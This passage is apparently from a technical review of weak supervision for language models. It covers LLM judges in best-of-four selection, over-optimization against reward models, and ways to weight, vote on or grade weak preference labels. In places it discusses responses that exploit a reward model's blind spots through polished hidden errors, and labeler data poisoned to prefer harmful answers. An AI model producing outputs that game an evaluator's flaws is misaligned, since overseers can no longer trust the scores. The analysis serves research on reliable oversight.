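### An audit of best-of-four selection

The prompts in Landesberg's audit came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Two of the four responses to each prompt came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a much larger Llama model. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each response separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

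The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall figure is higher because some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge can score those answers higher without being able to rank the answers to any one prompt. Selecting answers by the judge's scores captured 21.0% of the possible gain. The judge picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing.

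Adding a deliberately bad fifth response to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the share captured to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the other four. Like average accuracy, both measures depend on how many wide quality gaps the test contains.

Landesberg also tested five judges on about 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of gain captured |
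|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the share of the gain captured by selection is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, so the simple formula is quite accurate. It also worked on 512 mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and selection captured 30% of the gain.

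The formula did badly in the test closest to ordinary use, where one Llama model wrote all four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with GPT-5.2's, but captured only 2.2% of the gain. The test had only 24 prompts, so the low figure could easily be due to chance.

Tied scores explain part of the shortfall in the main audit, where the formula predicts 27% and the actual figure was 21%. The judge gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs, and on about 99% of prompts at least two candidates tied for the top score, so the final choice was partly random. The judge used only about 20 different scores, but that alone probably wasn't the problem, since in Landesberg's simulation a 20-step scale captured 54.9% of the gain and a continuous one 57.6%. Ties become common when a judge gives most decent answers the same score. In Sood's sample, GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of responses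 a score of 85 out of 100.

### Which model was the judge

The judge in the main audit may not have been GPT-5, as the audit reports. The audit's reference scores seem to come from an earlier project, described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and apparently the same five sources of responses. That project used the version of GPT-5 named in the audit to produce its reference scores, but its page on PyPI, a public software library, lists GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

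The figure of 21.0% may describe a much weaker judge than GPT-5. If GPT-5 was the judge in the audit, it agreed poorly with its own earlier scores. That seems unlikely, because GPT-5 captured 79.8% of the possible gain in Landesberg's separate test on 40 prompts. GPT-4.1-nano's correlations with reference scores from GPT-5.2 were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as those in the main audit.

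All five judges in the table show a difference between overall and within-prompt correlation, so the difference isn't specific to one model. But GPT-5.2's lead over the other judges may partly come from its similarity to GPT-5, because the reference scores probably reflect GPT-5's judgments.

### Asking for a direct comparison

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still prefer one when it sees them together. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the judge achieved 61.2% of the possible gain from choosing between the two responses, up from 21.1%.

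The separate scores tied on 3,662 of these pairs even though the reference scores differed. Direct comparisons were right on 78.5% of them. Accuracy rose from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones, so the error rate fell by a factor of nearly six. Landesberg doesn't make clear whether the figures for small and large gaps cover only the 3,662 tied pairs or all 7,000. If they cover all 7,000, they include 500 pairs with a deliberately bad response, which would have raised accuracy on the large gaps.

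The uncertainty about the judge matters more here. If GPT-5 both made the direct comparisons and supplied the reference scores, the rise from 66.3% to 94.1% shows that its comparisons match its own scores more often when those scores are further apart. If GPT-4.1-nano gave the separate scores, some of the improvement came from using a better judge rather than from direct comparison.

In Sood's sample, when GPT-4.1-nano gave two responses different scores, it ranked them in the same order as GPT-5 73.6% of the time. This rose to 82.0% when GPT-5's scores were more than 0.3 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of these pairs were responses to different prompts, so the figures don't show how well GPT-4.1-nano would choose among answers to one prompt.

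Direct comparison also did worse than separate scoring when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four candidates. GPT-5's share of the gain fell from 79.8% to 68.6%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts. The comparisons used at least twice as much text. Landesberg suggests that direct comparison helps only if the judge's comparisons are accurate enough, because forcing a choice also turns some harmless ties into errors.

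### The highest score is partly luck

A response can get the highest score because it is good or because the supervisor overrated it. When the candidates are close in quality, overrating matters more. With four candidates and a quality spread of 0.25, the winner's score averages 1.06 above the mean. Quality accounts for 0.06 of that lead and error for 1.00.

Choosing from 1,000 candidates instead of four raises the winner's lead in score to 3.34, but its lead in quality to only 0.20. A developer who watched only the scores would think selection was working very well. Quality still rises because, in this model, the errors are unrelated to the content of the responses.

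Quality can fall if very high scores indicate a flaw. Suppose *s* = 1, but one response in 1,000 contains a convincing mistake that puts its quality 2 points below average. The supervisor scores these responses so highly that one always wins when it is among the candidates.

| Number of candidates | Chance that one has the convincing mistake | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
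| 10 | 1% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.42 |

Selection works well with 100 candidates, but with 1,000 the user would be better off with a response chosen at random. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because the responses that cause it lower accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.2 percentage points.

This is called over-optimization, and it can also happen in reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022 with a fixed reward model in place of human labelers. According to Aouad and colleagues, they found that gold reward at first rose with the square root of the model's KL divergence from its starting version and later declined. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms, which is 0.6 for four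 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

### How far a developer can push a weak reward model

Gao and his co-authors didn't find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data, so Aouad and colleagues looked for one. In their theory, quality is normally distributed with spread *s*, and a developer has *M* comparisons and allows a distance *K* from the starting model. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain in quality can't exceed

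*s* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *p* is the share of all possible responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimization only risks favoring the reward model's errors. Because *K* is roughly log *n* − 1 for large *n*, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can usefully choose from about ten times as many candidates. The limit is also proportional to *s*, so it falls as the candidates get closer in quality.

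To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. All the responses came from one model.

The highest gold reward that selection reached grew very slowly, roughly in line with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log *M* by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Results were similar when the researchers, instead of training a model with reinforcement learning, simulated an ideal version of it by giving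 high-scoring responses more weight.

Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with noisy labels that followed the logistic curve, with the difference in gold reward as the gap. The noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, which shows how close two answers from one model can be. The peak reward still grew approximately with √log *M*. The fit for the smallest model was slightly worse, at 95.1%, and they suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out this much noise.

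That result is encouraging for supervisors whose errors are random and fall mostly on close pairs, but the experiment didn't include labelers with a shared bias or blind spot. With such labelers, the reward model would learn the bias more precisely from more comparisons, and choosing from more candidates would make it easier to find a response that exploits it.

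## Deciding which weak labels to trust

In experiments, researchers can sort a weak supervisor's labels by gold reward or expert rating. A developer who had such a measure for every pair wouldn't need the weak labels. In practice, the developer has to rely on rougher signals, such as the labeler's confidence and whether other labelers agree.

### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali and colleagues propose confidence-weighted preference optimization, which uses every weak label but makes the confident ones count for more. Their labeler is a small reward model, so it gives each response a score. If Δ is the chosen response's lead in score over the rejected one, the label's weight is

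weight = 2 × (σ(Δ) − 0.5).

The weight is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by 1, and 0.91 when they differ by 3. During the student's training, each pair's loss is multiplied by its weight.

A reward model trained on human comparisons predicts that its choice will match the human label with probability σ(Δ). If that prediction is accurate, the formula's weight equals the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. A label with a 55% chance of being right gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a 95% chance gets 0.9.

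The idea came from an experiment in which only the labels with the largest score differences were kept. The table shows gold reward accuracy, the share of test prompts on which preference training raised the student's gold reward. Each number is an average over three versions of the HH-RLHF data.

| Training labels | OPT-125M labeling for OPT-1.3B | Qwen 0.5B labeling for Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
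| All weak labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Weighting did better than keeping the top 30%, averaging 71.8% for the OPT student and 72.7% for the Qwen student. It also doesn't require the developer to choose a cutoff, and the best cutoff varied between datasets.

These results should be treated with caution because each comes from a single training run and is scored by another model. Weighting also came out ahead on average with GPT-4 as a second judge. The baselines vary within the paper. On the combined HH-RLHF data, the OPT student scores 64.4% with human labels in one comparison and 71.5% in another, and the higher figure is above weighting's 69.9%.

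Across 16 combinations of student and dataset, weighted weak labels beat unweighted ones 15 times and human labels 14 times, so the benefit probably isn't luck. But the unweighted labels came from a different labeler, trained with Tao and Li's method, that matched human choices less often, so some of the gain over them must come from better labels rather than the weights.

The filtering experiment avoids that problem but has another. Keeping only the confident labels changes which pairs the student sees as well as how accurate the labels are, and the confident pairs may be more useful no matter who labels them. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to train a student on human labels for the same 30% of pairs, and they don't report doing so.

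### When confidence is misleading

A labeler is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. Language-model judges can be very poorly calibrated. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters chose the more relevant of two passages for a search query. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its verdict. Among verdicts that stayed the same when the passages swapped places, average confidence was 0.97–0.99 for right verdicts and 0.95–0.98 for wrong ones.

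Gemma's average confidence in the 2019 data was 0.979 when it was right and 0.963 when it was wrong. The study concludes that confidence is useless as a sign of reliability, but these averages don't prove it. Gemma's stated chance of error was 3.7% when it was wrong and 2.1% when it was right, so more of the errors might still have been among its least confident verdicts.

The pairs on which a model's choice changed with the order of the responses are stronger evidence, because one of the two verdicts had to be wrong. On about 75% of these pairs, the model was more than 95% confident both times.

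Checking for contradictions worked much better than looking at confidence. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 85–93% of the time, compared with 72–77% for a single verdict. However, the check excluded between a quarter and almost half of the pairs.

Confidence may have worked better for Afzali and colleagues because they trained their labelers on human comparisons. This training fits score differences to how often people agreed with the choice. The judges' confidence had not been fitted in any comparable way to the accuracy of their relevance verdicts.

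A developer with some trusted labels can correct overconfidence by dividing every score difference by a constant. Suppose a labeler assigns 97% confidence to pairs it labels correctly 85% of the time. Halving its score differences lowers the confidence to 85% and each label's weight from 0.94 to 0.70. The labels stay in the same order of confidence, so this helps with weighting but not with choosing the most confident 30% to keep.

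No such correction will fix a labeler that is confident because a bad response looks good. Suppose that in 10% of pairs, a polished response hides a serious error. The labeler is confident on 60% of these misleading pairs, where it is always wrong, and it guesses on the rest. On ordinary pairs, it is confident 20% of the time, with 98% accuracy, and it is 60% accurate otherwise. Keeping only confident labels raises accuracy from 62.8% to 73.5%. But it also raises the share of misleading pairs from 10% to 25%, and nearly all the remaining errors favor the polished response with the hidden error.

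Afzali and colleagues added examples to the labeler's training data in which harmful responses were marked as preferred. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 70.1% to 62.2% without weighting and from 69.3% to 65.1% with it. Weighting made the drop smaller but couldn't prevent it, because the labeler had learned to assign high confidence to some harmful choices.

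Even without tampering, a labeler's high confidence can be hard to explain. In one published pair, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes. Neither response makes sense, but the labeler gave a weight of 0.9999 to "You can download it from your browser." The human annotator had preferred the other response.

### How many votes a close pair needs

Another approach is to collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. If the votes are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the number needed for a 90% reliable majority is roughly

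1.64 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½)².

The table gives the exact numbers and the quality gap at which a labeler with a sensitivity of 2 on the logistic curve would have each accuracy.

| Accuracy of one vote | Quality gap | Votes for a 90% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | about 160 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 41 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 5 |

When the quality gap between two responses is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed for the same accuracy. Pairs on which the labeler is already fairly reliable therefore need few votes, while the closest pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm, need very many.

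These numbers don't apply when one model votes repeatedly. Asking it again changes the random sampling of its answer, but not its knowledge, its biases or the two responses, so if it misses an error once, it will probably miss it again.

If any two votes on a pair have correlation *c*, *n* votes carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/*c*, however large *n* becomes. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million votes carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, far fewer than the 160 needed at 55% accuracy.

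Repeated votes from one model may be much more correlated than that. In Yagubyan's experiment, only 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the model's usual one. If a model this consistent is right 60% of the time overall, the correlation between its votes is at least 0.5, and any number of repeats would be worth at most two independent votes.

Combining people's votes also has limited benefit. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite figures from an earlier OpenAI study of Reddit summaries. Annotators agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons, and taking the majority vote of three annotators raised this only to 77%. When researchers on the project discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have helped them notice details they had missed, but some may have deferred to a colleague.

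### Consensus among different labelers

Votes from different labelers should be less correlated. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used agreement among several labelers to choose training data for a reward model that judged individual steps of reasoning rather than pairs of responses. A typical question was whether silencing one gene in a certain type of cell would change the activity of another.

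A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each step under three different prompts. Three smaller Qwen models also tried to finish the reasoning from that step, and each counted the step as correct if its attempts usually reached the right answer. The majority decided the label. Chan and colleagues then measured two kinds of consensus:

- Self-consensus is high when the labelers agree about the step itself.
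- Neighborhood consensus is high when they agree about the 20 most similar steps in the data.

They trained reward models on different groups of steps and used each one to pick the best of eight answers to questions about a cell type missing from its training data. With all the labels, the chosen answers had an F1 score of 64.0%. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true positives that are found. Training only on steps with high consensus of both kinds gave almost the same score with about 62% of the labels. Training only on steps where the labelers disagreed gave much worse results.

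Adding steps that the labelers disagreed on, but whose neighbors they agreed on, improved the results further. This fits Lang and colleagues' theory that a student can correct an error when similar examples are labeled correctly.

The method probably works less well when nobody knows the answer. The labelers had access to the correct final answer, which a supervisor judging a more capable model often lacks. The labelers also all belonged to the same model family, so they may share blind spots. Neighborhood consensus doesn't protect against shared blind spots, because it measures only whether the labelers agree about similar steps.

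### Ties and graded labels

Ties and graded preferences are another sign of how far to trust a label. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn such answers into numbers between 0 and 1. A clear win for response A is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. If *Z* is this number and *d* is A's lead in the reward model's scores, the training loss is

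−*Z* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *Z*) log σ(−*d*).

With *Z* = 1, this is the ordinary loss, which always falls as the lead grows. With *Z* = 0.75, the loss is lowest at a lead of 1.1, and with a tie, it is lowest when the scores are equal.

Using graded labels is closely related to confidence weighting. When two responses have equal scores, a grade of 0.75 pushes the scores apart as hard as an ordinary label with a weight of 0.5. But the graded label stops pushing once the preferred response's score is 1.1 higher, while the weighted label keeps pushing with decreasing force.

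To test the idea, Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to produce labels with different numbers of levels. They trained two small reward models on these labels and evaluated the trained models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons from other sources.

| Labels | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
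| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the finest labels beat two-level ones by about half a percentage point or less, so a developer who tested only on such pairs might have missed the benefit.

The share of ties had little effect on accuracy in a second experiment, which kept the number of pairs fixed. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy on RewardBench by 0.1 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma. With three-quarters ties, Llama gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.8. Training failed only when every pair was a tie, because the model can then fit the labels by giving every response the same score.

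The theory behind these results assumes that grades are right on average. If 80% of people would prefer a response, the grades that annotators give it should average 0.8. The simulated labels met this condition by design, but a weak supervisor's labels may not. If the supervisor can't see the error in an invalid proof and rates it as tied with a valid one, the loss trains the reward model to score them equally. Leaving the pair out would at least avoid this. It may therefore help to offer labelers separate options for "equally good" and "I can't tell", and to exclude pairs marked "I can't tell" from training.

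### Larger margins for stronger preferences

Llama 2's developers used grades differently. They subtracted a margin *m* from the chosen response's lead before calculating the loss:

−log σ(*d* − *m*).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one set of margins that Meta tried, from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". When two responses have equal scores, the loss is 3.05 with a margin of 3 and 0.69 with no margin. Training therefore changes the model most on the pairs that annotators considered furthest apart. The margins also helped Meta's helpfulness model most on those pairs.

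For Llama 3, Meta stopped using the grades to set margins in the loss and used them to filter the data instead. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers kept only the pairs graded "significantly better" or "better" and treated those two grades as the same label.

A fixed margin is somewhat arbitrary, since there is no clear reason "significantly better" should mean a lead of 3. Afsharrad and colleagues instead have the reward model learn where one grade ends and the next begins. It might learn, for example, that annotators say "slightly better" for leads between 0.4 and 1.2.

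They compared versions of this method with margins and two other ways of using grades, across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their best version had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 cases. That result is good but not decisive, and the comparisons didn't include a model trained without grades.

On RewardBench, learning from grades reduced a Llama model's errors from 433 to 282. The wrong response's average score lead in those errors also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues take the smaller lead as a sign that the remaining errors are on ambiguous pairs. Part of the fall could instead come from a change of scale, because dividing every score by 10 would shrink the leads without changing any ranking.

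The method was also robust to careless grading. Shifting every label by one grade hardly changed the results, and neither did replacing a quarter of the labels at random. But a weak supervisor's worst grading errors are unlikely to be random. A labeler fooled by a polished answer may call it "significantly better", and training with a margin would then push the two responses' scores furthest apart in the wrong direction.

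### Whether to drop close pairs

If labels on close pairs are unreliable and errors on them do little harm, the simplest policy is to discard those pairs. Some evidence supports this. Afzali and colleagues' student models improved when only the most confident 30% of labels were kept, and Sun and colleagues trained better reward models on cross-prompt pairs, which have wider quality gaps. Widening the gap between the two source models also helped Geng and colleagues' student models, but only up to a point.

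Gooding and Mansoor's own experiment suggests a limit to the policy. They regard agreement between annotators as largely a sign of the quality gap. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from Reddit summaries that several annotators had compared. One set had the highest agreement, one the lowest and one a spread of agreement levels, and the fourth was random.

The reward model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. The mixed set also gave the best results when the reward models were used to train a small summarizer, judged by its summaries' overlap with reference summaries.

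The sets also produced reward models with different strengths. On news summaries that experts had rated, the high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the mixed model. The mixed model did better on relevance, at 0.74 compared with 0.51, and on coherence. Training on obvious differences between summaries may help a reward model spot clear faults but not judge which of two decent summaries is better.

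The test may have favored the mixed set, because the researchers drew the test pairs at random, so those pairs probably had a similar spread of agreement. The random set also resembled the mixed one, and its model tracked fluency better. The finding that a set of only low-agreement pairs works badly is more reliable than any ranking of the other three sets.

*DC-W2S* also offers some support for keeping difficult examples. Chan and colleagues chose 100,000 examples so that the steps fell as evenly as possible into four groups, from high consensus of both kinds to low consensus of both. A reward model trained on these had an F1 score of about 64.5%, slightly better than one trained on all 351,000.

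Whether to drop close pairs depends on what the reward model is for. If it only has to keep a model from writing clearly bad responses, wide pairs may be enough. If it will choose among several good answers to one prompt, it needs to learn from close pairs. A developer could give close pairs a low weight, or pay a better labeler to judge them. Gooding and Mansoor suggest the second option, labeling obvious pairs automatically and reserving human effort for subtle ones. That would save money, but nobody would check the pairs on which a weak labeler is confidently wrong.

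### Checking a sample against experts

A small set of expert labels can show whether any of these signals work for a particular labeler. The sample should include pairs on which the labeler was very confident, since checking only doubtful pairs would miss its confident mistakes. The experts should judge each pair without seeing the weak label, and should rate the quality gap as well as choose the better response. If a second expert labels some of the pairs, the developer can also see how often experts disagree, which puts the expert label in doubt.

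Suppose experts check 200 pairs, half with low confidence and half with high:

| Labeler's confidence | Expert's rating of the gap | Pairs | Errors | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 70 | 28 | 14 |
| Low | 4 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| High | 0.5 | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| High | 4 | 70 | 7 | 28 |

The labeler is right on 66% of the low-confidence pairs and 87% of the high-confidence ones, so its confidence helps predict whether a label is correct. Dropping the low-confidence labels would remove 72% of the errors but only 55% of the lost quality. Seven high-confidence errors on pairs with wide quality gaps account for 28 of the 31 points of quality still lost.

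The developer should read those seven pairs carefully. If they have nothing in common, the errors may be lapses, and labels from other people or models could correct them. If the labeler favored a confident tone in all seven, or missed the same kind of bug, more votes from similar labelers won't help. The developer can write new pairs with the same feature and see whether the labeler gets those wrong too.

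A sample this small gives only rough error rates. Seven errors in 70 pairs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 19%, and even with no errors in 70, a rate of 4% would still be possible. If the developer uses the sample to choose a cutoff or correct the labeler's confidence, they should test the result on a separate set of expert labels, because the best of several rules will look better on the data used to choose it than it really is.

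The developer also needs a new sample when the responses change. In Afzali and colleagues' test with responses the student wrote during training, weighting gave no reliable benefit, which an expert check of the original pairs would not have revealed. On HH-RLHF, gold reward accuracy was 55.1% with weights and 56.3% without them. On Reddit summaries, it was 46.2% with weights and 44.1% without them.
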